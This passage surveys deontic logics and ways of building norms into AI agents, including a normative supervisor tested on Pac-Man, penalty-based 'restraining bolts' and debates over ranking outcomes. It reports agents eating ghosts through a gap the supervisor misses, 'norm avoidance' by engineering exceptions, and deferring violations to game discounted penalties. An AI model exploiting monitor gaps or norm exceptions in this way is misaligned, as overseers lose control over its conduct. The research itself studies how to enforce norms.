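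Chisholm's sentences cause no contradiction here either. If Jones stays at home, he has a duty to go and a duty not to tell his neighbours he is coming. The rule that he must tell them if he goes does not apply, because its condition is that he actually goes, and a duty to go does not satisfy it. An author who wants deontic detachment can instead make the obligation to go the rule's condition. The two rules about telling then conflict when Jones stays at home, and the author has to say which is superior.

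The rules handle exceptions better than a CP-net does. In the CP-net, Mary had to rewrite the condition of the ban on dogs to exempt blind residents. With the rules, she adds the defeater "blind ⇝ d" and leaves r1 unchanged. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) studies several types of permission that work this way, as exceptions to opposite obligations.

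With defeaters, the permission to keep cats also has a practical effect. If Mary later bans all pets, r5 blocks the ban for cats unless she declares the ban superior, but the ban applies to John's bobcat. In a CP-net, the new ban would contradict the tie for cats and make the whole net inconsistent.

Conflicts between rules also affect only the cases where both rules apply. If Mary bans fences around houses with cats, a household with a dog and a cat falls under one rule that requires a fence and another that forbids it. Neither rule is superior, so the program derives neither duty, and other households' duties don't change. But a program that only checks whether a fence is forbidden will find that it isn't and treat the fence as optional, even though the conflict is unresolved.

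Many legal duties come with a remedy for their violation, which the logic expresses by linking the two in a chain with an operator usually written ⊗. The rule "⇒ deliver on time ⊗ pay a penalty" makes delivery on time obligatory and, if the facts show that the supplier failed to do so, makes the penalty obligatory. Chains can be longer, and they imply an order. In this example, delivering on time is better than paying the penalty, which is better than doing neither. Governatori and colleagues combine such chains with ordered sequences of permissions.

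That order covers only the steps of one chain. A fence without a dog breaks r3 and a dog with a fence breaks r1, but the logic does not determine which is worse. The superiority relation does not help, because it settles only which of two conflicting rules applies. The CP-net ranks the fence without a dog higher.

Governatori and colleagues show that the time needed to draw all the logic's conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set. The forward sweep in a CP-net, which finds what to do given the facts, also takes linear time. Comparing two worlds in a CP-net is a different task and can take far longer.

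### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It will break a norm whenever doing so earns more reward. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes attaching a program that reasons in defeasible deontic logic to such an agent. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), also by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, reports tests of the program on thousands of games of Pac-Man.

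Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats 97 food pellets and avoids two ghosts, one blue and one orange. After it swallows a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and it can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers forbade this, following earlier work on a "vegan" Pac-Man. Before every move, the supervisor does the following:

1. It records where everyone is, whether the ghosts are scared, and which moves are possible.
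2. It adds rules that say what each move counts as. If a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating the ghost.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The agent chooses the remaining move that it expects to earn the most.

The "counts as" rules are essential because norms are stated in different terms from sensor data. An agent in a hospital may know that it has opened a file, but the rule it must follow is about violating patients' privacy.

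Sometimes every move is forbidden, for example when Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. The supervisor then scores each move by assuming that it is obligatory, counting the rules that apply and subtracting the number of rules that this assumption defeats. The agent may choose any move with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

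The score supplies the comparison of violations that the logic lacks, but it is a crude one. Counting norms obeyed minus norms violated, and leaving out the paint, gives Mary's four worlds these scores:

| World | Obeyed | Violated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no dog, no fence | r1, r3 | none | 2 |
| no dog, fence | r1 | r3 | 0 |
| dog, fence | r2 | r1 | 0 |
| dog, no fence | none | r1, r2 | −2 |

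The surgical robot that has run out of anaesthetic is a more worrying case. Operating obeys the duty to operate but violates the duty to anaesthetise. Waiting violates the duty to operate but obeys the ban on needless anaesthesia. Both options score 0, so the robot falls back on its learned habits, which may favour operating if it has learned that operations earn rewards.

The table below shows results for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts. Each row covers 1,000 games after 250 games of training.

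| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 870 | 870 |
| eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 790 |
| eat no ghosts, but after one violation anything goes | 91.4% | 1,232 | 48 | 49 |
| eat no ghosts and keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| eat no ghosts and keep out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 | 0 |

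The ban cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43 and hardly affected the number of wins. An earlier test of only 100 games had found no violations. Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man lacks a permitted move only when it is caught between two scared ghosts or stuck in a dead end with one.

Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without the supervisor detecting it. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the game first makes the ghost scared and then lets Pac-Man eat it. The supervisor checks the move before the ghost is scared, so no rule applies. The logic is sound, but the "counts as" rules do not cover this case.

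Keeping Pac-Man off the power pellets prevents all these cases but makes it play badly. It doesn't need the power pellets to win, but it learned to play without the norm, so it keeps trying to go where the supervisor blocks it. Its second choice is sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrives. In the last row, it cannot win because some of the food is inside the forbidden areas.

Under the rule that lifts the ban after one violation, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues say it broke the ban significantly more often than under the simple version. They suggest that it kept learning during play and that the extra rewards drew it into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The explanation is plausible, but if each of the 43 ghosts eaten under the simple ban was one violation, the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be due to chance.

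Every stated exception to a norm gives an agent a reason to bring that exception about. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to the way agents exploit flaws in a reward. If Mary allowed dogs on farms, an agent that wanted a dog might register the garden as a farm. The thesis proposes ways to discourage this. It also replaces the single set of rules with several advisers, each of which represents a different stakeholder and can argue that a norm does not apply in the current situation.

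Neufeld and colleagues also tested the contrary-to-duty norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. They replayed one situation in which every move was forbidden. With the new norm, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving east or west would break two rules instead of one. This is the right answer, but it comes from a single case, and the researchers had to reverse the direction of the "counts as" rules and add superiority statements to get it.

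On a laptop, SPINdle took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per move and a maximum of 97 milliseconds, with rule sets that rarely exceeded 50 rules. Scoring the moves when all were forbidden took about 46 milliseconds. This is fast enough for Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues expect problems for agents that must process a lot of data very quickly.

### From filtering to training

The supervisor's main weakness is that it never looks ahead, so it blocks forbidden moves but lets the agent enter states where every move is forbidden. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also uses the supervisor's verdicts during training, so that the agent can learn to avoid those states. Neufeld (2024) points out in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that this version could not tell which of two forbidden actions was less serious, and so could not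 learn contrary-to-duty norms. Neufeld instead counts the violations each action causes, and computes the verdicts as a function that the agent can consult without running the theorem prover at every step.

Another group kept the filter but changed the reasoner. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) encodes the same Pac-Man norms in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for solutions that satisfy all the rules. A solution may break a weak constraint, but this adds a penalty, and the solver looks for the lowest total penalty. The same computation therefore finds both the duties and the least bad action, without a separate score.

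Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, dropped the theorem prover and turned each norm into a penalty. (A restraining bolt is a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.) The agent violates O(q | p) whenever p is true and q is false, and it then loses a fixed number of points. What it tries to maximise is

reward for the task − r₁ × (violations of norm 1) − r₂ × (violations of norm 2) − …

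where r₁, r₂ and so on are the penalties. If a dog costs 10 points and an unfenced dog another 6, a household with a dog does better with a fence, as Mary wants.

Rewarding compliance and punishing violations can give an agent different incentives. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld give the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In ordinary logic, the rule is also satisfied when there are no pedestrians. A car that earned points for satisfying it could therefore collect them on an empty road, which would give it a reason to keep driving and never reach its destination.

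Choosing the penalties by hand is awkward when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) treats each norm as a separate objective, ranks the norms by importance and computes how large the penalties must be to enforce the ranking. In one test, an agent has to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and meeting the deadline ranks higher. The agent crosses a dangerous area once, because there is no other way out, but later avoids another even though it could collect more resources there.

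They also prove that if the norms never force the agent to choose between them, the best policy minimises the violations of every norm. The proof uses a discounted count, in which later violations matter less. With a discount of 10% per step, two violations ten steps from now have a combined weight of about 0.7, compared with 1 for a single violation today. An agent could therefore minimise this count by putting off its violations, even if this leads to more of them.

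The strict ranking caused problems when the group moved to neural networks and larger environments. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, explain that when there is always some risk of breaking the most important norm, the agent ignores everything else to reduce that risk slightly. A delivery robot whose first norm is never to bump into anyone would stay in storage. They allow a large improvement on a minor norm to outweigh a tiny loss on a major one. Their earlier method for computing the penalties does not work at this scale, so they search for suitable values by running trials.

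With penalties, the rules have the numerical weights that a logic of rules lacks, but people can no longer trace a particular choice back to a rule. The original supervisor could identify the rule behind each move it blocked, whereas an agent trained with penalties has learned only that some moves turn out badly. People can still read the norms and detect violations.

Another option is to check the agent after training. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) use a deontic logic to test whether a learned policy meets its obligations, and to modify the policy if it doesn't. They argue that working with the logic makes the trade-offs more transparent than adjusting rewards does.

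### Proving that an action is permitted

The Pac-Man supervisor allows any move it cannot show to be forbidden. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) had already proposed a stricter rule, under which robots perform only actions that they can prove to be permitted under an ethical code written in logic. In a talk the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) asked how we could know in advance, from reasons given in clear English, that robots in hospitals or on battlefields will behave correctly. A proof from stated norms can serve as such a reason, because people can check each step.

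The two approaches treat John's bobcat differently. Mary's norms do not forbid buying one, so a Pac-Man-style supervisor would let John's agent do it. The norms do not imply that buying one is permitted either, so a robot that needed proof of permission would not buy it. Requiring proof is the safer default for matters nobody has considered, but it can leave a robot with no action it can prove is permitted. When the anaesthetic runs out, operating breaks one norm and waiting, which means doing nothing, breaks another. Unless the code also includes norms for this emergency, the robot cannot prove that either option is permitted.

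Proofs also take time, though they are quick in defeasible deontic logic because its rules are simple. In more expressive logics, the search for a proof may never end, and no program can tell in every case whether a proof exists. A robot therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. A proof also shows only that the robot's ethical code permits an action. If the code ranks an operation without anaesthesia above no operation, a robot that has no anaesthesia can prove that it ought to operate.

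LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, uses theorem provers while people are still choosing a logic and writing the norms. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) explains that the framework represents many deontic logics in higher-order logic, a very expressive language that already has powerful provers such as Isabelle/HOL and Leo-III.

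If we treat a proposition as a function that maps each world to true or false, we can specify a deontic operator with a one-line definition, such as SDL's "true in every ideal world" or Hansson's "true in all the best p-worlds".

To switch from one logic to the other, the user changes the definition and the norms that use it, then reruns the same tests, such as whether Chisholm's sentences are consistent. The framework's developers say that representing a logic this way is difficult at first, but that small changes are then easy to make and their effects easy to see. The method can also express a norm about every member of a group, such as "Every dog must have a licence", in one formula, whereas a CP-net needs a separate variable for each dog.

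Such tools could have caught some of the errors in the CP-net literature. A program that checks each step against the stated definitions would have rejected the proof of the theorem about prescriptive CP-nets. Other deontic logics have had similar problems. In a 2017 article, Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen pointed out a conflict between conditions in José Carmo and Andrew Jones's logic of contrary-to-duty obligations. Carmo and Jones published a revision in 2022, and Kjos-Hanssen has written deontic logic for the proof checker Lean. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites all three works.

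### Norms that are neither true nor false

CPDL and the logics in LogiKEy treat "there must be no dog" as a statement that is true or false in a model. Many philosophers think this is a mistake because Mary's ordinance does not describe anything, so it can be in force or repealed, fair or unfair, but not true or false. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) notes that most deontic logics ignore this distinction and combine norms using "and", "or" and "not" as if they were descriptions.

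Input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre devised, represents a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires. It takes the facts as input and gives the duties as output. The norms themselves have no truth value, but a statement that a certain duty follows from them and the facts can be true or false.

The simplest operator collects the requirements of all the norms whose conditions follow from the facts, then adds everything these requirements logically imply. That last step brings back Ross's puzzle. However, a pair differs from an "if … then" statement in that it can't be applied in reverse. From "if there is a dog, there is a fence" and "there is no fence", ordinary logic concludes that there is no dog. If the only fact given is that there is no fence, the pair (d, f) yields nothing.

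Other operators feed duties back in as if they were facts, which gives deontic detachment. This fails as soon as someone breaks a rule. If a household has a dog, Mary's ban produces "no dog", and feeding that back in contradicts the fact that there is a dog. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every norm applies, and the household must both have a fence and not have one.

Constrained input/output logic prevents this by setting aside some of the norms. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) describes the procedure:

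1. Find every largest possible set of norms whose output is consistent with the facts.
2. Compute the output of each set.
3. Keep only the duties that appear in all the outputs.

If a household has a dog, the procedure has to drop only the ban on dogs. The remaining norms require a fence, which is the correct contrary-to-duty obligation. The ban does not appear in the output because the procedure follows Hansson in treating the facts as settled. Reporting violations therefore takes a separate check, as it does with a CP-net.

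If dog owners must have a fence and cat owners must not, a household with both animals has two largest consistent sets, one requiring a fence and the other forbidding it. No duty about fences appears in both sets, so the household gets no guidance. Defeasible deontic logic gave the same result when neither rule was superior.

To automate input/output logic, *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates the logic's operators into problems for SAT solvers, which Loreggia and colleagues also hope to use for CPDL.

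## Whether every duty can be expressed as a ranking of outcomes

In slides on machine ethics, Rossi treats an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions. A CP-net also produces a partial order, so on this view an agent can store an ethical theory in the same form as its user's tastes. CPDL and numerical penalties rest on a similar assumption. Many moral philosophers reject it because they think some duties limit what a person may do without ranking the outcomes.

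### Matching ethical theories with notations

Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, suggest different notations for different kinds of theory. For Kant's ethics they propose hard constraints, which rule out certain combinations of values. An action is impermissible if it breaks a constraint, permissible if it is one of several that break none, and obligatory if it is the only one. For utilitarianism they propose weighted constraints, since minimising the total penalty is equivalent to maximising total utility. Fuzzy constraints give each option the value of its worst violation, so good results elsewhere cannot make up for a serious wrong. CP-nets would suit "ordinal" theories, in which it is hard to put a number on how good an option is.

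The paper does not encode any theory in full. Loreggia and colleagues concede that Kant's test for actions does not resemble a list of forbidden combinations, and they suggest writing a separate list for each domain. They also warn that CP-nets cannot represent some orderings, such as the one the hospital wanted for its surgical robot, so a CP-net might only approximate the correct ethical ordering.

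Hard constraints have trouble with contrary-to-duty norms. Mary's three norms about dogs and fences leave one solution, a house with neither. If a household has a dog and will keep it, no solution exists, so having a fence and not having one are both impermissible. Like SDL, hard constraints sort worlds into only two classes.

### Killing one person to prevent five killings

The best-known objection to ranking outcomes comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). What Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights" tries to minimise the number of rights violations, whoever commits them. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* explains that this could justify punishing a person known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal,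 even the goal of reducing violations. He argued that people lead separate lives, so a benefit to others does not compensate the person who is sacrificed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) attributes the same structure to the most familiar duty-based theories, which forbid certain choices even when making one would prevent other people from making several like it.

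Suppose five people are each about to commit a murder, and you can stop all five only by killing a sixth, innocent person. A side constraint against killing forbids this. Loreggia and colleagues do not test their notations on this case, but doing so takes only a small CP-net.

The net has six yes-or-no variables, one for each possible killer, and no arrows. Each table ranks not killing above killing. The best of the 64 worlds has no killings, but you cannot bring it about. You can only choose between a world where you alone kill and one where you refuse and the other five kill.

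A chain of improvements from the world where you refuse to the world where you kill would have to change your variable from "no killing" to "killing", which is never an improvement. A chain in the other direction would have to make the same change to each of the other five variables. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the net neither requires you to kill nor forbids it.

Calegari and colleagues describe their approach as preferring situations in which people respect a larger set of prescriptions. Here "larger" must mean that one set contains the other. Suppose you could stop others from breaking five norms by killing someone. If you refuse, you respect the norm that killing would break, but the others break their five, so neither set of respected norms contains the other. If "larger" meant "more numerous", you would have to kill, because killing would break one norm and protect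 five.

Adding arrows between the variables does not help. For the net to rank refusing above killing, a chain of improvements must change each of the other five variables from "no killing" to "killing". The preference table for each of those five people would then need at least one row that ranks committing murder above not committing it.

The forward sweep seems to do better because it rules out killing no matter what the others do. But it treats their actions as fixed, when in this case they depend on yours. An agent that reasoned this way would also keep a trivial promise even if breaking it would prevent five murders.

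The other notations give a variety of answers:

| Encoding | Result |
|---|---|
| CP-net with six equal norms | the two worlds are incomparable |
| hard constraint against each of the six killings | both options are impermissible |
| hard constraint against your killing only | you must refuse |
| weighted constraints, penalty of 1 per killing | you must kill, since 1 is less than 5 |
| fuzzy constraints, same value for every killing | the two worlds tie |

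### Giving your own duty priority

A ranking can express the side constraint only if the worlds record who kills. If they recorded only the number of killings, a ranking that put five killings above one would also do so when all the killers were strangers. The six-variable net records who kills, but its tables treat your killing like anyone else's.

Wilson's conditional preference theories can give your duty priority with a single statement that your not killing is better than your killing, whatever the other five do, so refusing ranks above killing. A TCP-net isn't enough, because your refusal could outweigh one other murder but not five, as with Anna's and Carla's houses.

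This ranking applies only to you. If the constraint binds everyone, each person needs a ranking that gives priority to their own duty, and these rankings conflict. Your priority statement ranks a world where only Bob kills above one where only you kill. Bob's reverses that order, so a single set of preferences containing both statements is inconsistent. Mary's ordinance, by contrast, gives all her residents the same ranking.

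The priority is also absolute, so you could never justify a murder by preventing others, however many. Someone who thinks the constraint can be overridden in an emergency could use penalties instead. If a killing by you carries a penalty of 100 points and a killing by anyone else carries a penalty of 1, you must not kill to prevent 99 murders but must kill to prevent 101.

Giving your own duties priority over other people's may not be enough. Suppose you have poisoned five people and can obtain the antidote only by killing a sixth. All six killings would be yours, so that priority does not determine whether you may kill the sixth person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* notes the view that breaking a constraint is sometimes wrong even if it minimises your own violations. A ranking could express this view only if its worlds distinguished what you do now from what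 follows from your earlier acts, and if it gave priority to avoiding a violation now.

### Can every moral theory be recast as a ranking?

Putting your own duty first is an instance of consequentializing, a general method for turning a moral theory into a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. As James Dreier described it in 1993, the method counts the features of an action that are relevant under the theory as part of the action's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the prohibition is absolute, nothing else can outweigh it. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible moral theory can be recast in this way.

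The most mechanical way to express a moral theory's duties as a ranking is to place the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This reproduces the theory's verdicts but needs them as input, so a programmer can't use it to discover what the theory requires in a new case. It can still be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar recasts his theory's verdicts about cases where the facts are certain as a ranking, so that he can use decision theory to extend them to uncertain cases.

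Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories cannot be recast. Brown requires one ranking of all possible worlds, which must be complete and transitive and must apply to everyone. An act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same set of possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both.
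- No moral dilemmas: at least one available choice is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is also available.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two worlds. World y is at least as good as x if choosing y is right when only x and y are available. Since there are no dilemmas, every pair is comparable. Suppose the ranking were not transitive, so that y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is wrong when the choice is between x and z, so by dominance it is wrong when all three are available. If y were right among the three, z would by dominance be wrong when compared with y alone, which contradicts the assumption that z is at least as good as y. So y is wrong too, and by the same reasoning so is x. All three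 choices would then be wrong, which is a dilemma, so the ranking must be transitive.

Side constraints violate agent neutrality because you and Bob must choose differently between a world where only you kill and one where only he does. Theories with several absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition, as the hard constraints against all six killings did. Some theories that permit acts that are less than the best violate dominance.

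Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Dreier and Portmore claim only that *plausible* theories can be recast as rankings of outcomes, and Portmore lets the ranking vary from person to person. Brown considers ranking pairs of worlds and agents, so that one order covers everybody. But no one has to choose between an outcome ranked for you and one ranked for Bob, so many such orders would give the same verdicts, and none of them would be *the* good that everyone should maximise. This matters for defining consequentialism, but much less for an artificial agent, which can use any ranking that gives the right verdicts.

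Philosophers have also questioned whether side constraints need a separate ranking for each person. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard defends a consequentialist theory that combines agent-neutral value with constraints on each agent.

Dreier responds to Brown's second condition by arguing that theories with dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson instead allows cyclic rankings, in which A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so that every choice is worse than some alternative. A GCP-net can contain such a cycle, as in the example of the household with both a dog and a cat. But the consistency check treats the cycle as an error in the norms, so a programmer who believes in real dilemmas would have to distinguish them from drafting mistakes.

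CP-nets also differ from Brown's main definition because they can leave worlds incomparable, so the best options can be defined in two ways. If a best option must be at least as good as every alternative, neither killing nor refusing qualifies in the six-variable net, and you face a dilemma. If an option counts as best when no alternative is better, both qualify and you may do either. Brown prefers the second definition, on the grounds that consequentialism must permit an option when no alternative is better.

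But this definition ignores the difference between ties and incomparability. If we make all the tied worlds in a finished ranking incomparable, the same worlds remain unbeaten. An agent that chooses any unbeaten world therefore treats John's bobcat just like a cat, even though the net represents weak and strong permission differently.

Even if every duty could be recast as a ranking of outcomes, CP-nets might still be inadequate, because they cannot represent every ranking. Paul Hurley raises a more basic doubt in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* He argues that even Kantian and Aristotelian ethics resist recasting, because the new version either leaves out features that matter to the original theory or includes them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. The second result need not matter to a programmer who only wants the right verdicts, but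 the first would make the agent act wrongly.

### Features that count in both directions

Moral particularists such as the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy hold that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Having borrowed a book is usually a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it. If particularists are right, a fixed list of good and bad features cannot guide an agent.

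Conditional tables allow for some of this, as Mary's two rules about fences show. Loreggia and colleagues count such conditions as an advantage of CP-nets, because judgements about trolley cases suggest that people's ethical views depend on context, sometimes for no clear reason.

The difficulty is the size of the tables. As Rossi and Mattei note, CP-nets are compact only if the conditions do not involve too many features. Each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows:

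| Parents | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 524,288 |

GCP-nets can use fewer rows when one rule covers many cases with few exceptions. But if the answer can change unpredictably with every combination of features, any notation will usually be long, because a table of 524,288 unrelated yes-or-no answers contains 524,288 bits of information. In that case the objection applies to any written code of ethics, a conclusion many particularists would accept.

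In *What Matters and How It Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) show that a very large class of moral theories can be represented by specifying which properties matter in each context and how they matter. An agent would still need a way to recognise those properties. Awad and colleagues make a similar point about standard CP-nets, which they consider useful only when the context is clear or any reasoning about it happens elsewhere.

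### Permission to do less than the best

Most people think that some good acts go beyond duty. Suppose Anna may keep her savings, but giving them to a hospital would be better. CPDL cannot express this, because it makes giving obligatory if giving is better, all else being equal. Ranking the two options equally would permit both, but then giving would be no better than keeping the money.

A defender of CPDL could reply that the ranking measures compliance with norms, not overall goodness. A tie would then mean only that Anna complies either way. This reply is consistent, but an agent would need a second ranking to determine which of two permitted acts did more good.

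Satisficing theories use one measure of goodness and permit any option that is good enough. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

| Well-being of the available options | Options that are right |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120, 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in the first situation and right in the second, although the option worth 100 is available in both. This violates dominance, so no single ranking of the kind Brown requires can reproduce the theory. CP-nets also have a problem with this rule because they contain no numbers from which to calculate 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that satisficing lets people prevent good outcomes for no reason, and that any threshold may be arbitrary.

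Another reply uses two rankings and forbids an act only if a single alternative is better on both. Ted Sider's self/other utilitarianism ranks outcomes by everyone's well-being and by the well-being of everyone except the agent. Under this theory, you may give your last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache even if your own is severe, because keeping it would be better overall but worse for others.

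Sider's theory does not let you favour yourself. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away is better both overall and for others, so the theory requires it. A variant called Schefflerian utilitarianism replaces the overall ranking with one that gives the agent's well-being ten times the weight of anyone else's.

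| Choice | Relief for everyone | Relief for others | Relief with yours counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep both tablets | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| give both away | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Keeping the tablets is now better on one ranking and giving them away is better on the other, so you may do either. If the same tablets could help eleven strangers, you would have to give them away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the factor of ten seems arbitrary.

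An agent could store the two rankings as separate CP-nets but could not merge them into one. The merged table for the tablets would rank keeping them above giving them away and also the reverse, making the net inconsistent even though you are free to do either.
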